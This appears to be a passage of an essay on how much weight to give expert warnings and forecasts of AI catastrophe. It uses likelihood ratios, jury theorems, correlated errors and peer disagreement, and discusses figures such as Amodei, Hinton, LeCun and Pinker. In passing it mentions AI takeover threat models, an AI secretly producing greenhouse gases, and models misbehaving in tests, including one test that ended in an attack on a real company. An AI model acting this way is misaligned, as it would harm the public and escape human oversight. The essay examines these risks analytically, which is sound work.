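Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI. Windows Central reported this as a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all", and Scribner gives his range as 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. But Amodei counts severe economic disruption among AI's serious risks. If his 25% includes that or a permanent dictatorship, his probability of extinction could be far lower.

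Hinton told CNN, much as he told the BBC, that anyone who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". His range is therefore no reason to prefer an estimate of 15% to one of 8%.

Christiano's statement is useful even without a number because it is conditional. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Someone who thinks alignment will improve in time can accept this and still have a low p(doom). Christiano also separates losing control from its consequences, saying that most people "could" then die.

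Hubinger named an outcome and a deadline but no policy, so his figure averages over futures with and without a slowdown.

### What the sceptics deny

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, also thinks that any figure for p(doom) is a wild guess. He is more confident that AI doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. That doesn't quite contradict the 2023 sentence, since governments can give priority to a less likely danger if they have neglected it. But it does challenge anyone who worries more about AI than about nuclear weapons, which already exist and can kill hundreds of millions of people.

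Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, made a stronger denial about a shorter period. He said there was no chance that 2030 would be the end of the world. Hubinger's 10% estimate covers the decade to 2036, so he could agree with Huang about most of the next four years without changing it.

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer argues that wiping out humanity would be harder than people assume. He regards pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible threats. If he is right, forecasters should lower their estimates of the chance of extinction, but not necessarily of the chance that AI kills a million people. The difficulty of killing everyone also doesn't make it harder for an AI system to take control of governments or armies while leaving most people alive.

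US senator Mark Warner dismisses much of the talk of AI doom, but he wants Congress to set AI safety standards by the end of 2026.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has criticized the reasoning behind the warnings for years. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling discussions of the threat "unmoored from" evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI. He thinks believers reach a frightening conclusion by piling one dubious assumption on another. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the passage on his blog, found it harsh but said his own view was not far from it.

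In autumn 2026 Pinker made four arguments in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander. In the first, he argues that every intelligent system is a mechanism that handles some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine.

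Alexander replies that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. Successive models have improved at translation, forecasting, planning and many other skills at once, often without special training in each. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any one test. He adds that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though "bigger" is ambiguous when comparing a tall thin man with a short fat one.

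Alexander also says that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome simple errors, such as failing to add one trophy to two, and doubted in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially". Later models solved such simple problems and far harder ones.

This record is a good reason to discount Pinker's forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but it does less to weaken his point about experiments. A very capable system trying to design a pathogen might still have to test it on living cells, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice. Better test scores also don't show that a system would pursue such a goal, so that claim needs separate arguments.

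### How far one statement should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For example, the claim might be that AI will cause extinction or disempowerment unless development slows. Suppose a particular insider has a 60% chance of issuing a public warning if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 2.

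Now suppose a reader starts out thinking the claim has a 2% chance of being true. In 1,000 imaginary worlds that look the same to this reader, the claim is true in 20 and false in 980. The insider warns in 12 of the 20 and in 294 of the 980. The claim is true in 12 of the 306 worlds with a warning, or 3.9%. The warning roughly doubles the reader's estimate, but the reader still thinks the claim is very probably false.

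The same calculation raises a reader's estimate from 20% to 33%. Two people can therefore agree completely about how trustworthy an insider is and still disagree about the danger after hearing the warning. Silence is also evidence, and it lowers the 2% estimate to about 1.2%, because the insider was more likely to stay silent in the safe worlds (70%) than in the dangerous ones (40%).

The example works only for an insider whom the reader picked in advance, whereas Coxon came to public attention because he issued a warning. Suppose 1,000 insiders each decide independently whether to quit and raise the alarm, with probability 0.5% if the claim is true and 0.25% if it is false. Any given insider is still twice as likely to speak out if the claim is true. But the probability that at least one of them speaks out is 99% if the claim is true and 92% if it is false. Learning only that somebody at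 an AI company has resigned with a warning should therefore raise the reader's estimate from 2% to about 2.2%.

The details of a warning therefore matter more than the fact that someone gave one. A second or third warning adds more evidence if the speakers reached their views separately.

A statement is no evidence if the person would have made it whatever happened. Another warning from a campaigner who has predicted doom for twenty years therefore adds little, as does another dismissal from a critic who has dismissed the danger at every stage. A change of mind is more informative. In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in slowing down, but in 2026 he favored it. He cites the acceleration of AI research since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, both of which other people can examine. But he changed his mind about policy, and did not say that his probability of catastrophe had risen.

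### What the speakers stand to gain

Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people took the post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. A company that warns that its technology could overpower humanity is also telling investors that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called such claims useful "hype & puffery" for companies about to sell shares.

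Burry also suspects the leading companies of trying to hold back competitors who are catching up. Safety rules can have that effect, because a large company can spread compliance costs over far more revenue than a small one. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation but opposes limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told OpenAI and Anthropic that they could agree not to build superintelligence without seeking special treatment from regulators.

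A coordinated slowdown could also save the companies money. Each buys enormous amounts of computing power partly because its rivals do, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without any falling behind. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His support for it is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than a decision to slow down alone would have been.

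However, several large AI stocks fell by 4 to 8% after the essay appeared, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). That counts somewhat against the theory that Amodei was talking up the industry, although Anthropic's own shares were not yet trading, and one analyst still expected the company to have a "blockbuster" flotation.

Some of the warnings are also old enough to be hard to explain as marketing. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 essay, before OpenAI existed. He had no AI model to advertise, though an alarming essay could still have helped him recruit people to a new laboratory.

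Those who deny the danger have interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train their models, so Huang would lose sales if training slowed. Broadcom also makes AI chips, and its shares fell by 4.8% on the day Hock Tan, of Broadcom, said the debate had not changed his view of long-term demand at all. Trump, who called fears of AI destroying the world a "hoax", wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Cybersecurity firms, by contrast, stand to gain from warnings. Shares in CrowdStrike rose by nearly 14% the same day, and its chief executive said that dangerous models were already in circulation.

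Concern for reputation can also discourage people on both sides from publicly changing their minds. A researcher who has built a career on the danger would be embarrassed to say that it had been small all along, as would an academic who has spent years mocking the danger to say that it was serious.

These motives make a speaker likely to say the same thing whether or not it is true, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, but they don't show that the claim is false. Suppose a company would warn of catastrophe with probability 60% in a dangerous world and 55% in a safe one, because fear helps sales. Its warning should raise a 2% belief in the danger only to 2.2%. If a chip-maker would deny the danger with probability 95% in a dangerous world and 99% in a safe one, its denial should lower the same belief only to 1.9%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why statements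 from interested parties, in either direction, should barely change anyone's mind.

Readers can check these people's arguments without having to trust them. Huang says existing liability law should come before any new rules. That argument has some force for cyberattacks, whose victims can sue, but none for extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a case.

### When a statement costs the speaker something

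Courts are more willing to believe a statement that harms the person who made it, on the theory that people rarely damage themselves with a lie. The same reasoning applies to public statements about AI risk if the harm is real, the speaker expects it, and no hidden benefit makes up for it. Suppose the probability of such a warning is 20% if the danger is real and 2% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the warning should raise a 2% belief in the danger to 17%.

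Coxon gave up a stake in Anthropic by leaving shortly before its flotation. He told Axios that he had been there for four months and that employees must stay for six before they receive any stock, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Giving up that stock makes it hard to believe that he was promoting Anthropic's shares.

The lost stock is better evidence that he wanted to leave than that he meant what he said afterward, because he would have lost it even if he had left quietly. By his own account, he first decided only to leave, because he could no longer be part of the work. Speaking out brought further losses, such as the goodwill of future employers, but also more than 125 million views and a public role. Even on the most favorable reading, his losses show only that he was sincere, and people have given up a great deal for beliefs that turned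 out to be wrong.

His admissions against his own case may deserve the most trust. He accused Anthropic of irresponsibility but said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, though he worried about what it would do as the pressure to win increased. He and Hubinger also said current models don't threaten extinction, even though leaving that out would have made their warnings more alarming.

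Eric Xu of Huawei made a different kind of concession when he suggested that Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to perceive the risks that American companies report. Few executives volunteer that their country's industry is behind, but he had little to lose by saying so, because the remark supported his conclusion that Chinese companies should keep building more powerful models. If he is right about what Chinese developers can see, their lack of alarm is poor evidence that there is nothing to fear.

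Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Without details of what the company gave up, outsiders can't give this claim much weight. His commitment to embedded evaluators is easier to test, because it came before any rival had agreed to do the same and because the evaluators' job includes reporting incidents the company might prefer to keep quiet.

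Sincerity and inside access add more credibility to some claims than to others. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence is strong evidence, because he works on alignment and would probably know of a plan, and because the admission could only embarrass his employer before the flotation. His 10% estimate is weaker evidence. He knows more than most people about how today's models misbehave, but the estimate concerns the coming decade and systems that nobody has built, and he has no inside knowledge of those.

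## How much does agreement among intelligent people prove?

An outsider who can't judge Hubinger's reasons or Hinton's might still be impressed by how many able people share their worry. Many researchers have spent their careers on AI, and about half of those who answered the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. They live in different countries and work for competing companies, and some helped invent the methods they now fear. A patient without medical training would accept a diagnosis that a hundred doctors shared, and an outsider might trust these researchers for the same reason.

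The argument from expert agreement holds if the experts agree on something definite, their expertise covers the question, each is more likely than not to be right about it, and they reached their views separately.

### How a crowd can outperform its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its individual members. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, he assumed that everyone has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that one person being right makes it no more or less likely that another is.

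Suppose that 101 judges each independently have a 60% chance of being right. On average, about 61 of them will be right. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 judges err, which happens about 2% of the time. With 11 judges, the majority would be wrong about 25% of the time, and with 1,001, less than one time in a billion.

By the same theorem, if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of the 101 is right only 2% of the time. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. If that applies to forecasts about AI, enlarging the panel would not make its majority more likely to be right.

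Condorcet's theorem is hard to apply to AI risk because few researchers give a yes-or-no answer. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about 74% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 25%. If they had to vote on whether it will happen, they would presumably vote no. Taken literally, the theorem would then imply that humanity is practically certain to survive, although many of the same people see a real chance of disaster. It would be more useful to ask them whether the danger is large enough to deserve serious attention. The majority's answer could carry weight if the voters' errors are independent.

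### What happens when people share their errors

AI Impacts respondents filled in the questionnaire separately, but that doesn't make their errors independent. Many of them had read the same papers and learned the same methods, so if those are misleading, many respondents will be wrong in the same way.

Suppose the 101 judges share evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time, which gives each judge a two-thirds chance of being right. The other 20% of the time the evidence is misleading, and each judge has a one-third chance. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority is now right only about 80% of the time, even with a million judges, because it is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

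For numerical estimates, a simple formula gives the number of independent opinions that a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If n people's estimates are equally precise, their average is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Here ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical.

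| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the errors of a thousand people correlate at 0.3, their opinions count as about 3.3 independent opinions, and adding a million more people would make almost no difference. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can yet measure researchers' errors about a catastrophe that may never happen. But even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand opinions would count as only about ten independent ones.

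An error that everyone makes in the same direction is worse still, because it doesn't average out. In a contest at a country fair, people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average guess was close to the truth. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains that such errors cancel when they are independent and fall evenly on both sides of the right answer. If all researchers overestimate AI risk by five points because they share a mistaken assumption, their average will also be five points too high, however many respond. If they all underestimate it, the average will be too low in the same way.

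### Ten warnings, or one warning ten times

A reader who counts copied opinions as separate ones can greatly overreact. A 2% belief corresponds to odds of 1 to 49, and a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles those odds. Ten independent warnings double them ten times, to 1,024 to 49, or about 95%. If nine of the ten people repeat the first one's argument, the odds double only once and the belief rises to about 4%.

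Most real groups fall in between. If ten people's errors correlate at 0.3 and follow a bell curve, their warnings provide as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones and raise the belief to about 12%.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out that a second expert's agreement adds evidence to the extent that she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. If a follower adopts a guru's opinions 80% of the time, whether they are true or false, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80/80, or 1, and adds nothing. If a critical colleague agrees with the guru 90% of the time when he is right but only 60% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, so it adds some evidence even if she first heard the idea from him.

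An expert's agreement can count even if she didn't discover the danger alone. She may have run her own experiments, or tried to refute somebody else's reasons and failed. The leaders who endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours had little time to do either, although some may have examined the question years before. Similarly, not all 1,300 people who signed the July letter investigated the question independently.

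### Why experts' opinions resemble one another

People who work for competing AI companies don't necessarily form their opinions independently. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Coxon had trained models at both companies. Colleagues see the same internal results, which may be excellent evidence but should be counted only once. They also talk to one another and may lose standing if they dissent. Sceptics have shared influences too. A generation of researchers who watched earlier promises about AI fail might be slow to notice when one comes true.

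Self-selection also makes safety researchers' opinions more alike. Many chose their field because they already thought the risk was high, so near-unanimity among them would be weak evidence of how persuasive their arguments are to people who started out undecided.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's guesses. They paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, and let them revise their answers over several rounds. Between rounds, some students saw the group's average, some saw everyone's individual guesses, and some saw neither. Among students who saw other people's answers, estimates became more similar and confidence rose, but the group's collective estimates did not become more accurate.

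Agreement is particularly misleading in a group that starts out biased. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in such a group move toward the most common answers, so the group appears to agree on a value that may be far from the truth.

Discussion isn't always harmful, though. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence depends on how widely the first guesses vary and how concentrated influence is in a few people. Discussion can also spread a good argument to people who hadn't thought of it. Researchers who change their minds for that reason may well be right, but a reader should count the argument once, however many of them it persuaded.

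### The agreement of 241 language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) found much closer agreement among AI systems than among AI researchers. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, five times each. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% answered between 0% and 70%.

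If the models were independent judges, their average would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 points. But Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published expert polls, and their developers' choices about how to shape those answers. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Anyone who cites the models in support of the surveys may therefore be counting the surveys twice.

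Some of the pattern is harder to explain as repetition of the training data. Models that cost more to use, and are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave about 13% at the expensive end of the range and 7% at the cheap end. Kauk considers whether better models have more accurate information about their own abilities, but his data can't establish this. Newer models gave estimates that were closer together than those of older models, but that could equally be because they share more training data. Repeating the question with models trained on data with the published estimates removed would help settle this.

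### Goldman's five tests

When experts disagree, outsiders can't avoid choosing between them. Goldman suggests looking at five things: the arguments each side presents, how many other experts agree with each side, what qualified people think of each side's competence, each side's interests and biases, and each side's track record.

An outsider often can't check the technical claims in an argument, but can see whether one side keeps answering objections while the other ignores them. Goldman treats this as modest evidence that the side answering knows more, but warns that a quick, polished debater can give the same impression. Alexander, for example, answered Pinker's complaint that "intelligence" is vague better than he answered Pinker's point about experiments, so an outsider might trust Alexander more about how capable AI will become than about how dangerous it will be.

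Counting the experts on each side helps only if they are reliable and at least partly independent. Goldman says he wouldn't side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions. He also denies that an outsider should presume experts are independent until shown otherwise, since people in the same field often learn from the same authorities. For AI, the number of experts who agree is far stronger evidence that the danger is worth taking seriously than it is for any particular probability of catastrophe.

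Credentials are little help in deciding which side is right. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award for work that qualifies them to explain how neural networks learn, but not to predict how governments would respond to a dangerous one.

A bias shared by a whole field is harder to see than one speaker's bias. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In AI, both sides have a collective interest, since safety researchers can attract money by stressing the danger and companies can attract it by promising that the danger is manageable. But an outsider can't expose bias by the same kind of comparison, because there is no large, disinterested group with equal knowledge.

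Goldman thinks track records may be the best test of an expert. Most people can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in advance, but on the day anyone can see whether it was right. If the astronomer is right repeatedly, people have good reason to trust the next prediction. Forecasters can build the same kind of track record on AI capabilities, but not on extinction, because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast, and a forecast without a deadline can never be proved wrong.

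Some philosophers doubt that outsiders can judge well between experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the search for a general method. Goldman presents his tests as exploratory and doesn't claim that they always settle a dispute. For AI, they narrow the range of experts it is reasonable to trust but don't show who is right.

### Who is an expert on AI catastrophe?

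A forecast of extinction depends on several kinds of knowledge. People who build AI know most about what it can do and how it fails in testing. Security specialists know how attackers break into systems and what defenders can stop, and biologists know how hard it is to make and spread a pathogen. Economists study how quickly businesses adopt new technology, and historians know how governments have handled earlier dangers. Skilled forecasters may know less about each subject but have more practice turning mixed evidence into a probability. Kauk notes that forecasters and subject experts have disagreed about the risk by a factor of about ten.

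Suppose an AI researcher gives a 50% chance that somebody builds an AI able to threaten humanity, a 50% chance that it would then try to take over, and a 40% chance that it would succeed. Multiplying these gives a 10% risk. Security specialists and biologists might have good reason to change the 40% to 4%, which would lower the risk to 1%, or to 80%, which would raise it to 20%. Asking a thousand more AI researchers could not correct the 40% if they all lacked the knowledge those specialists have.

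Agreement among a few specialists from each field who had read one another's work might therefore be stronger evidence than agreement among a much larger number of AI researchers. LeCun's doubts and Hinton's fears are both most credible when they concern neural networks, and less credible when they concern whether armies, laboratories and power grids could withstand an attack.

### When equally informed people disagree

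Even researchers with the same training and evidence disagree about the risk, and philosophers dispute how much such disagreement should lower a person's confidence. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which holds that someone who disagrees with an equally good judge should consider both equally likely to be right.

Elga's argument starts with two friends watching horse races. Whenever they disagree about which horse won, one friend remains 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she would have to believe she had been right about 70 times and her friend about 30. She would conclude that she was the better judge without ever checking a result. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that she should have been only 50% confident each time.

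He accepts that if 99 equally able people independently reach the same answer to a sum, someone who reached a different one should become very confident that the 99 are right. This reasoning is close to Condorcet's, and it is why deferring to a large group of experts can seem obviously correct.

But people rarely regard their opponents as equally good judges of a controversial question. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about most of the other questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Similarly, a believer and a sceptic about AI catastrophe may also disagree about how fast the technology will improve, whether test results mean much, and how well companies respond to danger, which gives each grounds for discounting the other's judgment.

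An outsider may find that all the intelligent people he trusts agree about AI partly because he stopped trusting those who didn't. That would make their agreement weaker evidence. To check, he can ask whether he would have rated the people he trusts just as highly before he knew their opinions.

Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view gives too much weight to opinions and too little to the evidence behind them. He imagines a mathematician who has found a valid proof. She shows it to her colleagues separately, and they all reject it. Kelly thinks she should lose some confidence, because so many able people are unlikely to be wrong. But he thinks the proof is still powerful evidence, so what she should believe depends on the proof as well as on everyone's opinions.

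Another problem for the equal weight view is that some equally able philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it seems bound to become less sure of it (Weatherson 2013, *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*).

Elga and Kelly write about disagreement between equals, but most people who read about AI know less than the researchers. These readers have more reason to defer where the researchers agree, but deference doesn't settle whether to follow Hinton or LeCun. On Kelly's view, the evidence consists of the researchers' arguments and experiments as well as their opinions. An outsider who can follow even some of the arguments and experiments learns more than one who only counts how many researchers hold each opinion.

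### Eminent people have erred in both directions

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. The agronomist William Paddock and the diplomat Paul Paddock had made a similar forecast in *Famine 1975!* the year before. Severe famines occurred, but none on that scale. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertilizer and irrigation, raised harvests faster than the population grew. India's wheat crop rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

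These writers were right that the population would grow enormously. It has more than doubled since 1970, but they wrongly assumed that farming couldn't keep up. Ehrlich specialized in butterflies, but William Paddock had the relevant training and made the same mistake. Alarm about population also helped to justify India's mass sterilization campaign of the mid-1970s, in which officials pressured or forced many people to have the operation.

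Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made the opposite mistake in September 1933. He told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get useful power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Albert Einstein expressed similar doubts in 1934. The physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. Scientists discovered how to split uranium in 1938, and American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945.

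Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released. He went wrong by extending that judgment to methods nobody had discovered. Coxon and Hubinger say that current AI models can't cause extinction. They could be right, but that would be weak evidence about models that don't exist yet. The population forecasts are a warning to the other side, because the solution to a danger may also be something few people expect.

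Two famous mistakes show that many eminent people with relevant knowledge can make the same error. They don't show how often experts are right, and anyone can find a famous mistake that suits their side.

### What agreement can still do

Agreement among intelligent people can justify an investigation much more easily than it can justify a slowdown. Even if all their warnings together raised an outsider's estimate of the risk only from 2% to 4%, that would be ample reason to fund research, demand access to the companies' systems and examine the arguments closely. A slowdown would require far greater sacrifices, and the case for it also depends on how much of the risk it would remove, which we can't learn by counting worried people.

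Agreement among researchers also means that anyone who disagrees with them should explain why. Someone who puts the risk of extinction or disempowerment below 0.1% is contradicting most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey, and should be able to say what those researchers got wrong. Vermeer does this, at least for extinction, by arguing that killing everyone would be very difficult, but Trump doesn't when he calls the danger a hoax. Someone who puts the risk above 50% should also explain why, because about three-quarters of the same researchers put it below 25%.

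## Can anyone forecast an event like this?

Goldman argues that the best way to judge experts is by their track records, but nobody can have a track record of forecasting human extinction. Some people may still forecast it better than others, perhaps because they are good at predicting related events. But it may also be that every estimate in this debate is a guess that governments should ignore.

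The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that governments should ignore such estimates. They reposted the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They object to how governments use these estimates because, in their view, a state that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and a percentage alone doesn't provide one. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, an expert panel whose work includes risk forecasts.

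### Past cases and theories

Most risk estimates are based on how often an event occurred in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. An insurer, for example, can use its records of house fires. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

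Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to forecast an extreme event. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Deadlier attacks were rarer, and their frequency fell along a regular curve. Extending that curve to human extinction gives a three in a billion chance that terrorists cause it within 50 years. But if the curve bends slightly downward beyond the worst attacks on record, the chance could be a thousand times lower. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously.

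A good theory can replace missing records. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often larger ones should occur. Physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory predicts how AI companies, governments and future AI systems will behave. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by comparing its computing power with the brain's, but that calculation does not show whether people would lose control of it.

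Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Leaders already have to judge the chance of events with hardly any precedent. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet a president who arms a country fighting a nuclear power must consider how likely escalation is. A president who refuses to give a number still makes that judgment, but expresses it in a word such as "negligible". In one exercise, 23 NATO officers translated common expressions of likelihood into percentages, and their answers varied widely. Giving a number at least lets other people see how far they disagree.

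Numbers can confuse people too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this bewildered experts. They think forecasters turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which politicians then turn back into vague fears.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Even without past cases or a theory, forecasters could point to their success on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ordinary forecasting scores can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers.

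In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two disagree on only one question in a hundred, and their average scores barely differ. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which severely penalizes confident mistakes, or around a trillion under the Brier score, which averages squared errors.

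A test of only rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose the second forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If 1% were right, about three of them would happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. In reality, almost certainly none would happen, so a few hundred suitable questions could reveal the exaggeration.

But skill at forecasting coups or earthquakes might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nobody would believe an accurate election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

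Waiting to see what happens won't settle the argument either. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%. They have given survival probabilities of 80% and 99.9%, so if humanity survives, that favors the second person by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25. A single warning with a likelihood ratio of 2 would be stronger evidence about who was right.

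### Uncertainty doesn't make the risk small

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. They point to self-selection among AI researchers and add that a high p(doom) can signal commitment to AI safety. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers 0% for something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to give higher estimates.

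Humility can have the same effect. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption within 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high.

Other habits push estimates down. People tend to assume the future will resemble the present, and they avoid frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive. They also leave these reasons out of their argument because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI.

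A reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil suggested that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they are "likely to increase x-risk", as the essay claims. Another reader imagined reliable news that aliens would arrive in 20 years. People would have no reference class or theory for judging the danger, but few would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

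These readers are right about what follows from ignorance. A democracy may reasonably ask those who want restrictions to justify them first, but this doesn't make the danger smaller. A minister who rejects a slowdown because they think the risk is negligible is also relying on a forecast that is no easier to check than Hubinger's 10%.

### The Breakthrough Journal's objection

In November 2026, two writers in the Breakthrough Journal criticized p(doom), drawing on years in environmental politics disputing predictions of ecological collapse. They claim no special knowledge of AI. In their experience, new dangers usually turn out to be much like old ones, so they consider it more useful to examine how a disaster would happen than to argue about its probability.

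They show that asking only about extinction can produce odd results. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions might die. It considered extinction through deliberate warming plausible, because an AI might secretly produce huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't make more warheads. They would rather study catastrophes short of extinction, including the use of AI by criminals and governments.

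That is a good reason to forecast several outcomes separately, as LEAP does. Forecasting still has a purpose, because anyone comparing a cyberattack with an engineered pandemic has to judge which is more likely.

Their argument against the idea of misalignment is weaker. They say the idea is incoherent because people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys its instructions. Calling the first case misuse and the second loss of control removes most of the confusion. They also say that every high-profile incident involved models in tests designed to push the models' limits. That is somewhat reassuring about the products people use today, but the test in July 2026 ended in an attack on a real company.

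### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Evidence can partly answer whether forecasting skill carries over to unfamiliar events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on two decades of predictions by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. On average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one.

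Later tournaments identified superforecasters, who did much better. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cover decades, and nobody has shown that the superforecasters' advantage lasts that long.

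The Forecasting Research Institute tried to apply these methods to catastrophes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts, joined teams, read each other's reasons and revised their forecasts. The institute paid prizes for persuasive explanations. For distant events, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts, because it could not wait until 2100 to award prizes.

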